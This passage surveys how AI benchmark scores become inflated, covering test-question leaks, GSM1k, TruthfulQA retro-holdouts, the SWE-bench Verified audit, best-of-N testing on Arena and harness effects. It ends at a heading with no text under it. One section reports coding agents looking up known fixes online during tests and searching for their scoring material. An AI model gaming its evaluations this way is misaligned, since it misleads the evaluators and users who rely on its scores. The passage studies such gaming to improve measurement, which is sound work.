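CoNLL-2003 began as a shared task in the style of the evaluation campaigns. Participants got common data and had to find the names of people, places, organizations and miscellaneous other things (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*). Researchers kept using its test set, Reuters stories from December 1996, for almost twenty years. For *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) labelled Reuters stories from 5 to 7 December 2020 in the same way. They mixed in some of the old stories to check that they were still following the original style.

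Here the ranking did change. Several systems from 2018 to 2020 that had done very well on the old stories dropped six to eight places, and T5-Large, a language model from Google, rose eleven. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to 2.7 more points on the new one, so anyone following the old leaderboard would have underestimated how much the field had improved.

To see whether reuse was responsible, Liu and Ritter shuffled the articles in the original data into new training, development and test sets, and retrained the systems. Most did slightly better than on the official test, including nearly all of those that had done badly on the 2020 stories. We would expect this if the systems hadn't overfitted to the official test, but Liu and Ritter had the resources for only one shuffle, and it may have produced an easy test set.

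Liu and Ritter then looked at the age of the systems' pretraining text. ELMo, one of the systems that dropped in the ranking, had been pretrained on news from 2007 to 2011. When they pretrained it on news from 2016 to 2019 instead, its drop in score on the 2020 stories shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%, while its score on the 1996 stories hardly changed. So most of ELMo's apparent failure to generalize came from old pretraining text, a problem that a test set from 1996 could not have revealed.

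Kyle Gorman and Steven Bedrick also reshuffled the data in *We Need to Talk About Standard Splits* (2019), with less reassuring results. They tested part-of-speech taggers, programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, each of which had been reported as the best on the standard test set. They reproduced the published ranking on that set, but some of the differences did not hold up reliably when they split the data at random. The taggers' scores were so close that chance in the choice of one test set could have put them in the wrong order, so the results need not mean that the developers had overfitted.

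### Old campaign data

Research on TREC's old collections had a different problem, which Timothy Armstrong and colleagues described in *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009). They gathered about ten years of published results from these collections. Dozens of papers reported improvements, often statistically significant, but the best scores had hardly risen. Researchers had mostly compared their new methods with weak baselines, many of them worse than the median system in the original TREC round. In a campaign, every group would have seen the strongest competitors' scores at the workshop, but a group working alone with a retired test set could choose its own baselines.

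*Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional transcribers on NIST's 2000 test of telephone speech. One part of the test, Switchboard, consists of conversations between strangers, and the other, CallHome, of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's researchers gave the recordings to transcribers the company already used, who had error rates of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome.

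The claim depended on the human error rate as much as on the machine's, and the human rate was hard to measure. The usual figure for conversational speech had been 4%. Microsoft's follow-up, *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017), describes such measurements as having been "somewhat murky" and discusses how much effort a fair comparison should require of the transcribers. IBM arranged its own transcription for *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), and its best transcriber had an error rate of only 6.8% on CallHome. IBM concluded that machines had not yet reached parity on Switchboard and were far from it on CallHome.

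The Switchboard part was also unusually favourable to machines. Nearly all of the standard training recordings were conversations between strangers, like the test, and most of the people in the test also appear in the training recordings. This makes little difference when comparing two recognisers, since both have the same advantage, but it matters a great deal when comparing a recogniser with human transcribers, because that comparison depends on the absolute error rate.

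### Why rankings outlast scores

Yadav and Bottou give a statistical reason why rankings should hold up better than scores. Suppose classifier A gets 200 of 10,000 digits wrong and classifier B gets 170 wrong. There are 40 digits that only A misreads and 10 that only B misreads. All the other digits cancel out of the comparison, which gives

z = (40 − 10) / √(40 + 10) ≈ 4.2

The evidence that B is better than A is strong enough to survive a correction for about 4,500 comparisons on the same test set. A's error rate by itself is much less certain. After a correction for only 50 experiments, its 95% confidence interval is 2% ± 0.5%, which includes B's 1.7%. The simple correction assumes that researchers planned the comparisons in advance, so these figures are too optimistic for real research. But they show how researchers can still use a test set to tell which of two systems is better long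 after its absolute scores have become unreliable.

The advantage is greater if the systems make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers agree with one another much more than their accuracies alone would suggest. If two systems give the same answer on 85% of 10,000 pictures, the standard error of the difference between their scores is at most √(0.15/10,000), or about 0.4 points. It would be almost 0.6 points for two systems that are each right 80% of the time and make unrelated mistakes. Developers who select among similar systems therefore have smaller chance differences to select on. Real progress is still possible, because two systems that disagree on 15% of the pictures can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

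Similarity between the systems is the best supported of the proposed explanations, because the researchers both measured it and tested its effect. It also fits the changes in ranking. The image systems were mostly networks of one general type, and they kept their order on new pictures. The name-finding systems were of several types, and their order changed. But the name-finding comparison concerns a change in the data, not test-set reuse, and the paper leaves open whether the effect extends beyond image classification.

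Another proposal is that overfitting is harder when a question has many possible answers. The majority-vote attacker could reverse a set of mostly wrong yes/no answers to get mostly right ones. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, a wrong guess rules out only one. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that the number of categories limits how much anyone can overfit with a given number of submissions. A follow-up, *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), works out how much overfitting is possible.

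These proofs assume an attacker who knows nothing about the right answers. A developer with a good classifier can usually narrow a picture down to two or three dog breeds, so the effective number of categories is much smaller than 1,000. Having many categories also doesn't seem necessary to avoid bad overfitting. Systems in NIST's i-vector challenge chose between only two answers, and the results still showed no sign of it, although that evidence was weak.

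Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, ask how much information a system could have absorbed from the test. They imagine an expert who fell asleep when the test set was made and has just woken up, and consider how long a message the expert would need to rebuild a given system. The message can leave out anything the expert already knew, but it must include any design choices that researchers have discovered since, because test scores may have influenced those choices.

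A short message means there are few systems to choose from. With b bits one can describe at most 2^b systems, and putting that number into the formula for systems fixed in advance gives a maximum gap of

√((b ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n))

ImageNet researchers usually report scores on a set of 50,000 pictures. If a system could be described in 500 bits, the gap between its score on that set and its accuracy on new pictures from the same source would be at most 5.9 points with 95% probability, however many systems people had tried. For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, the limit would be 13 points. Arora and Zhang report useful limits of this kind for many modern systems, for which older theory often gives no guarantee. A limit of several points makes the near-zero measured overfitting less surprising, but can't explain it.

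The drop in scores and the survival of rankings therefore probably have separate explanations. Scores fell mostly because the new data were harder or more recent. Rankings survived because the change affected similar systems similarly, and because reusing the old test sets had done little damage. The researchers who rebuilt the tests could only estimate that damage, and only for systems that others had published. Their studies would have missed developers who overfitted badly and never published the result.

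All of the explanations also assume that developers learn about the test through scores, which was not always true of SQuAD. Its organisers kept the test answers secret but published a development set with answers, which developers used constantly to choose between systems. Miller and colleagues found that systems still scored about the same on both sets, except for three that their developers had trained on the development set.

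## How test questions reach language models

Most systems in the image and digit tests learned from publicly known training examples. A test question could reach one of these systems only if a developer added it to the training data, as three SQuAD teams did with the development set. Companies that build language models gather their own training text, much of it from the web, where public tests also appear. A model can therefore learn a test's answers even if nobody at the company has looked at its score on that test.

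The damage depends on how good the model already is. Suppose it has memorised the answers to a share L of the questions and gets a share a of the others right by its own ability. If the leaked questions are of ordinary difficulty, then

score = L + (1 − L)a

inflation = score − a = L(1 − a)

In the chemistry example, L was 0.286 and a was 0.72, which gives the eight points. A complete leak would add 60 points to the score of a model that could answer 40% of the questions unaided, but only 5 points for a model that could answer 95%. So a strong model may have seen the old questions even if it does about as well on new ones.

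### Routes into the training data

The simplest route is a web page that reproduces the test. Deleting such pages is not always enough, because the answers may also appear elsewhere. The 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified are real faults that programmers have since fixed in public software. The answers are in the projects' own code, and release notes describe some of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) points out that many companies train on these projects.

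A test question can also reach a model in different words. Someone might reword it for a homework forum, or a website might translate the exam into Spanish, but the answer stays the same. Companies also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. If that model memorised an exam, some of the chemistry problems it produces may be the exam's questions with different numbers. *BAITBENCH* cites research on leaks through datasets derived from benchmarks in similar ways. A company that buys practice problems from a contractor runs a similar risk, because the contractor's writers may have based them on a public test.

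Testing a model means sending it the questions, even if they are unpublished. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote new mathematics problems and had to send them to companies' servers to test the companies' models. They believed that companies do not usually train on such queries, but they withheld a few problems as a precaution.

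### Ways to detect a leak

Developers commonly search their training text for runs of words that also occur in a test, and delete the matches. This misses paraphrases and translations, which share few such runs with the original. More thorough searches also compare meaning, but they can still miss an answer that appears without its question. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, for example, compared training tasks with the test problems but excluded the reference answers. That is a reasonable way to find copied questions, but it would miss text such as a release note that reveals a fix.

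Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test questions, because companies seldom publish it. *Task Contamination* (2023) could inspect only the small datasets that others had used to fine-tune (briefly train further) two open models, Alpaca and Vicuna. It looked for examples of the same kind of task as the test, a broader category than leaked questions. For a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Vicuna's data contained 33 examples and Alpaca's contained none. Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than the model both were built on, and Alpaca scored 3.1% higher. The two differed in other ways too, so the 33 examples may not be the reason for Vicuna's larger gain.

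A tester who doesn't have the training data can check whether it included a question by giving the model the opening and seeing whether it continues word for word. In a variant, the tester removes a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject could give the right answer, but would have trouble guessing exactly how the author phrased a wrong one. A long exact match is therefore good evidence that the model was trained on the question, but a failure to match is weak evidence that it wasn't, because a model can learn an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

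In 2023, Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a test that uses the order of the questions. The tester calculates the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the model was not trained on the file, every order is equally likely to score highest, so the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so. This gives the tester a known rate of false alarms, which the completion test lacks. But the published order has to be arbitrary, since even a model that was not trained on the file might assign a higher probability to an order that groups questions by topic. The test also misses questions that appeared separately or in paraphrase in the training data, and it needs probabilities that many companies do not provide.

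Testers can also compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ends. A sudden drop at that date suggests a leak, but harder new questions would lower scores too, and companies often continue training a model on newer material after the announced cutoff. Testers can check for a change in difficulty by running models older than both sets of questions. Both rebuilt language tests described below included this check.

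### GSM1k

OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, in 2021. By mid-2024, the best models had reported scores above 95% on it. Zhang, Da and their colleagues at Scale AI, a company that produces training data, commissioned a replacement, GSM1k, to find out how much of these scores came from leaked test questions.

The researchers hired people to write the problems and used no language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a given number of steps. A second group solved the problems without seeing the answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed both this check and a further quality check. The researchers then removed some problems with large answers, since large numbers are harder for models, and kept 1,205.

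They checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked for the odd one out. People were right 21.8% of the time in 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so this could be chance.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.1 on the old problems and 4.4 on the new ones, a difference too small to mean much with so few people.
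- They ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are older than GSM8K, and found little difference. This is the weakest of the checks, because models of that age solve very few problems of this kind in either set.

Scores were up to 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every Phi and Mistral model, whatever its size, did worse on GSM1k, while leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about equally well on both. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorised GSM8K.

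In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) applied stricter similarity tests and found evidence that GSM1k does differ from GSM8K. A small difference in difficulty could explain part of the drops, and strong models would lose fewer points because of it, as the best image systems did on the new CIFAR-10 pictures. But Zhang and colleagues also compared models with similar scores on GSM8K. Some kept their scores on the new problems while others scored much lower, which harder problems alone would not explain.

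They then tried to find out whether memorisation was the cause. For each model they calculated how probable it considered the text of the GSM8K test problems, averaged over the number of characters c:

(1/c) × Σ log p(next piece of text | everything before it)

A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it was trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test text tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version the highest, yet both lost about the same amount. The Llemma models' training data included a few GSM8K problems, according to their developers, but these models lost very little. Math-Shepherd lost a great deal although it did not assign the test text an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic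 data on the steps of solutions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned GSM8K's solutions this way without being trained on the problems themselves. They also suggest that some developers collected problems similar to the test's, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score, which is adaptive overfitting.

The leading models' results may be due to their makers' greater care about leaks, or the models may have been good enough that leaks hardly mattered. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of its largest model alone. The inflation formula also supports this explanation, since a model able to solve 95% of the problems can gain at most 5 points from leaks.

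GSM1k was only a temporary solution because its makers promised to publish it by June 2025, which would expose it to the same leaks as GSM8K.

### Retro-holdouts

Haimes, Wenner and their colleagues built a retro-holdout, their term for a held-out set created years after the original test. They based it on TruthfulQA, which asks about topics many people have false beliefs about. Its makers had chosen some of the questions by trying candidates on a version of GPT-3 and discarding those it answered correctly. That version is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the selection. The researchers therefore rebuilt only the questions on common misconceptions that had not been filtered this way.

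They required the new set to pass four tests at the 5% level:

1. Models older than TruthfulQA had to score about the same on both sets.
2. The questions had to be as similar to one another in meaning as the original ones were.
3. A language model trained to tell the two sets apart had to do no better than chance. It was right 53.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing.
4. People who saw two old questions and one new one had to be unable to pick out the new one. They were right 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing.

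Passing meant only that a test had found no significant difference. For two of the three older models, the margin of error on the difference in scores was 7 to 8 points, so the first test could have missed a moderate change in difficulty. The margin for the third was about 3 points, so its result is more reassuring.

Haimes and colleagues then ran 20 newer models on both sets, and some scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. GPT-3.5 lost 13.1 points, GPT-4 lost 11.1 and Mistral 7B lost 8.5. An earlier study had asked the same three models to fill in a missing wrong option, and they had matched the original exactly on 10%, 12% and 15% of TruthfulQA questions, respectively. Mistral 7B had the most exact matches of the three but the smallest drop. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but completion tests may be a poor guide to how much a leak has inflated a score.

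The results of Haimes and colleagues do not establish their conclusion that developers game evaluations, because a company that collected web pages indiscriminately could get the same inflation unintentionally. Haimes and colleagues also found inflation in leading companies' models, where Zhang and colleagues had found almost none. Both findings can be right. Leading models could solve nearly all the GSM8K problems without a leak, so a leak could add little to their scores. GPT-4's 11-point drop means that it got at least 11% of the new TruthfulQA questions wrong, so a leak could raise its score more on that test. Reasoning also helps less with a question about a popular myth than with arithmetic. However, the evidence for the larger figures comes from part of one test, and the study has not shown that other tests are inflated as much.

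### The SWE-bench Verified audit

Each SWE-bench problem gives a model a bug report and the project's code from before the fix. The model changes the code, and the evaluator runs tests to check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified. The best score later rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI investigated whether the models or the benchmark caused the slow progress, and published the results in February 2026.

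As part of the investigation, OpenAI's reviewers looked for faulty tests in the 138 problems that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have. For instance, one problem's tests required a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentioned. In 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the problem description. For example, the tests for one problem covered a repair of three separate bugs, but the problem described only one of them.

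The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult problems, which makes 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500 in the whole test. If a model couldn't solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. Faults like these lower scores and are unrelated to contamination.

To look for leaked solutions, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns on each problem. GPT-5 had the problem, its repair and its checks. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Claude quoted a comment from the code word for word. Because GPT-5 might have given the answers away in its prompts, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints and reviewed the published examples by hand.

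Leaks and faulty checks can hide each other. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the problem did not specify. The model's reasoning included the fact that the software had introduced this setting around version 4.1. This leaked knowledge let the model pass a faulty check that a better programmer without it would probably have failed.

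Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement over the previous six months. Leaks could have inflated scores by less than that, since a model could have guessed some of the unstated requirements, or by more, since leaks may also have helped on ordinary problems. OpenAI doesn't estimate the inflation or report how many of the 500 problems each model remembered something about. The audit therefore proves that some answers had leaked to all three models, but not that the leaks account for most of their scores.

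OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had created the test it was criticising, and competitors also used it, but OpenAI's evidence included its own models. The *SWE-bench Verified* page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Looking up answers during the test

Many coding tests now run agents, which are models that can execute commands and work through a task in many steps. An agent with internet access may be able to find a fix it never saw in training. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (2026), Jain measured this for Cursor, a company that sells programming software and has its own model, Composer. "Reward hacking" means getting a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

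Jain ran the models under the usual conditions and then under a stricter harness (the software and limits a tester uses to run a model). The stricter harness removed the project's history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages.

| Test | Model | Usual score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |
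| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

The older Claude model lost less than a point on either test. Jain concludes that newer models look up answers much more often, though the GPT models did not show the same increase.

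A second model reviewed the records of Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-bench Pro and attributed 63% of its successes to finding the known repair. Those successes covered about 55% of all the problems, yet the score fell by only 14 points. That is close to the 14.8 points that the inflation formula gives with L at 0.55 and a at 0.73, the strict score. Opus had apparently looked up many repairs that it could have worked out itself.

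Cursor has a commercial interest in how rival models score, but its own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro, which makes the result more credible. The size of the drop is specific to these conditions. Jain says that it depended on the instructions, and that telling models to keep working without stopping led to more attempts to find the answer. Cursor's copies of the tests also predated a change by SWE-bench's maintainers to remove later project history. Blocking the internet may have prevented some legitimate research, so some of the lost points may not have come from copied answers. But the strict scores still include whatever the models remembered from training.

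During tests, agents have also searched for the material used to score them. Anything they found this way never entered the training data, so a search of that data would not reveal it.

### Practising for the test task

None of the methods for detecting leaked questions should find anything if a model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions that are not in the test. Some developers openly mix questions and answers into the main training text or rewrite part of that text to resemble test tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more systematic method. The researchers scored a sample of web documents by their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples, trained a program to predict these scores for the remaining documents, and used the predictions to select training text. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately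 similar to the examples, so the method mostly selected related material rather than copies.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave their 56 models equal practice, which wiped out the newer models' lead, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. To estimate the lead at equal amounts of computation, they fitted

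accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is the amount of computation used in the model's main training, c is the level below which models score no better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is how much higher the newer models score.

The researchers also produced the lead artificially by giving copies of older models one round of practice. The copies then led the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, somewhat more than the newer models' real lead. When the researchers gave both groups the full practice, the lead shrank to 0.6 points on each test. This is good evidence that the adjustment removes an advantage gained through practice, because they knew exactly where this advantage had come from.

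The adjustment also changed the ranking of model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly more accurate than Meta's Llama 2 models for the same amount of computation, and the Pythia models, from a research project that had probably included little such practice, did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families had about the same accuracy for a given amount of computation. The adjustment also reduced measured progress since November 2023 to about a sixth of its apparent size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K.

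Practice also lowered the computation models needed to do better than guessing on MMLU, from about 10²² arithmetic operations to about 6 × 10²⁰. Researchers had taken such thresholds as evidence that an ability "emerges" suddenly in large models. In this case, many of the smaller models seem to have done poorly mainly because they lacked practice at the format.

Wang and Heckel (2026) showed in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that the result of the adjustment can depend heavily on the choice of practice material. They trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a standard test varied by more than 16 points. Many tests also have no suitable practice set.

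Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer, which teaches the model the format. The model then practises on the test questions without their answers, attempting each one many times and getting a reward whenever an attempt matches its own most common answer. In Wang and Heckel's comparison, specialised versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points in published scores. After all of them, including the original, had practised this way, the lead almost disappeared, though versions that had learned from the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

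Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by giving models further training on half the questions and testing them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so the models probably hadn't merely adapted to the particular questions they trained on. Earlier contamination is still possible, because if a model had memorised answers from the whole test during its main training, the further training might have helped it to produce them on both halves.

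Equal scores after practice may also mean that one model learned to solve mathematics problems during the practice, while the other already had that skill. Wang and Heckel attribute much of the lost lead to familiarity with the task, but practice on 600,000 mathematics problems, as in the earlier experiment, may teach some mathematics along with the format. The adjusted scores measure how well models do after the same preparation, which may differ from how well they did before it.

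Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare practising for tests to altitude training. Runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not forbid altitude training, and athletes everywhere came to regard it as a good way to prepare. The researchers think banning practice for tests would be as futile as banning altitude training, because nobody can reliably detect it and competition encourages it.

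Whether it is fair for a model to practise a test's tasks depends on what people take the score to mean. If users actually want those tasks done, practice makes the model more useful, and it deserves its higher score. But MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, and few users need a model to choose among four options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran MMLU without listing the options, the newer models' lead fell to less than a point. Nobody had cheated, but the newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, so it would have been wrong to read their higher scores as evidence of greater knowledge.

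## Testing many versions and reporting the best

A company that tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score can inflate its result even on questions nobody has seen before, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate.

### The best of N

Suppose N versions are equally good, and their scores differ only through independent, roughly normal chance errors with standard error s. On average, the best score will then be too high by

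inflation = m(N) × s

where m(N) is the expected value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27.

Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, shows what this means in practice. Visitors type any request they like, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site, now called Arena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength π_i such that

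probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The rating is a logarithm of this strength, on a scale like the one used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51.4% of the votes.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reproduced Arena's text leaderboard from the end of November 2026 in *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The top model, a version of Google's Gemini 4, had a rating of 1527 ± 10 after 4,255 votes. If that is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 5.1 points. After 1,000 votes, the minimum for a listing, it would be about 10.5. The best of several equally good versions would then be too high by these amounts:

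| Versions tested | Inflation in standard errors | Points, 4,255 votes each | Points, 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 24 |

Only 26 points separated the top ten models. An extra 10 points would have moved the tenth model up to fifth.

When versions of one model are scored on the same fixed test set, their scores share much of the same chance error. On Arena, each version gets different visitors with different requests, so these errors are almost independent. Fresh questions protect against leaks, but they also slightly increase the advantage of reporting only the best-scoring version.

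### Private tests on Arena

Arena lets companies test unreleased models under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 such models from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. The companies could see the results and choose which version to publish. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few votes.

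To measure the benefit of testing many versions and reporting the best, researchers entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which got 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was noise. That is correct, since each rating had a standard error of about 11 points and two identical models would differ by 12 points on average. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between two noisy ratings will publish the higher one. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably wasn't all noise.

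The two sides disagreed most about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues reported simulated advantages of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 from testing twenty in another. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily, and put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points from the formula above.

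Much of the disagreement disappears once luck is separated from real differences. Suppose the versions' true ratings also vary, with standard deviation t. The best measured rating will then exceed the average version's true rating by m(N) × √(s² + t²), which has two parts:

luck = m(N) × s² / √(s² + t²)

real advantage = m(N) × t² / √(s² + t²)

If s is 5 points and t is 15, the highest-rated of 27 versions would lead the average by about 32 points, of which 28 would be real and 3 luck. The chance error in a rating is too small to produce gains as large as those in the simulations, so they would have to come mostly from real differences. Arena was right that large gains require better models, at least by its voters' standards. Singh and colleagues were also right that a company that tests 27 versions on Arena has an advantage over one that has to guess which of its versions the voters will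 like.

Arena said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic groups and suspected that only some developers knew they could run several. Even with equal access, a university laboratory with one model would have little use for permission to test many versions.

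### Access to the voting data

Companies that test on Arena also learn what its visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its votes. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues counted "open-weight" models separately. Anyone can download these models, but their training data or code may be secret. They received 29.7% of the data, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

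Data on past requests help developers because visitors repeat themselves. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer with last month's requests has therefore already seen a few of this month's and has a good idea of the rest.

To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues gave three copies of a small model the same amount of further training but varied the share of data that came from Arena. GPT-4o judged the three models' answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 requests from ArenaHard, a fixed test that Arena's team built from visitors' requests.

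| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Going from a 23.5% to a 49.9% win rate would be worth about 200 points on Arena's scale, far more than any company could gain from luck. The MMLU scores didn't improve, so the model hadn't become more knowledgeable, and the gain looks like the result of training on the test task.

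Arena pointed out that no humans had voted in this experiment. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure is for models in general and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data. The experiment makes it likely that such training raises a model's rating with real voters, but doesn't show by how much.

### Llama 4 and the new rules

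Meta released a different version of Llama 4 Maverick from the one tested on the leaderboard. The tested version came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the version they could download. The public version gave shorter, plainer answers. Arena released more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests so people could see its long, chatty, emoji-filled answers.

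More votes would not have corrected this, because the rating, even if it was accurate, was for an experimental model that the public didn't get.

Arena's current rules, updated on 30 April 2026 and published as *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, address both problems. A company that wants a model rated shortly before its release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the rating until it has tested the public version. When a company releases a model it has already tested privately, Arena marks the rating as preliminary until the model has enough new votes.

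New votes remove the effect of luck, though perhaps slowly. If Arena adds them to the old ones, a rating that starts 10 points too high will still be 5 points too high after the number of votes doubles, and 1 point too high after it grows tenfold. Most of the top ten models in November 2026 had more than 17,000 votes, so luck in private tests can have had only a small effect on their ratings by then. Luck matters more at launch, when newspapers report the rating.

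Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Arena still allows as many versions as its system can handle, shows private results only to the developer, and lets the developer withdraw an unreleased model before the test is finished. Readers of the leaderboard can see that a rating is preliminary, but not how many versions the company chose that model from.

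### How much depends on the harness

A developer with only one model can still choose among many test conditions. Epoch AI divides these into the setup of the test, such as the wording of the instructions, and the way the tester accesses the model. It found that scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and guide it through a task, hugely affect scores on tests of agents, especially with weaker models. It also found that the largest source of errors was the companies that host models for others to use. Bugs in these services can lower a model's score, especially if the model is new. The Decoder's report on the analysis notes that testers rarely disclose many of these choices.

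This freedom does not always inflate scores. Epoch AI also compared developers' scores on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, with its own, and most agreed closely. But GPQA only requires a model to answer questions, which depends little on the harness. The harness can matter more than almost anything else when a model has to take hundreds of actions and remember what it has learned.

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of this kind, made up of simple games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. In the official harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons for the low score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the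 model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score rose to 38.3%.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

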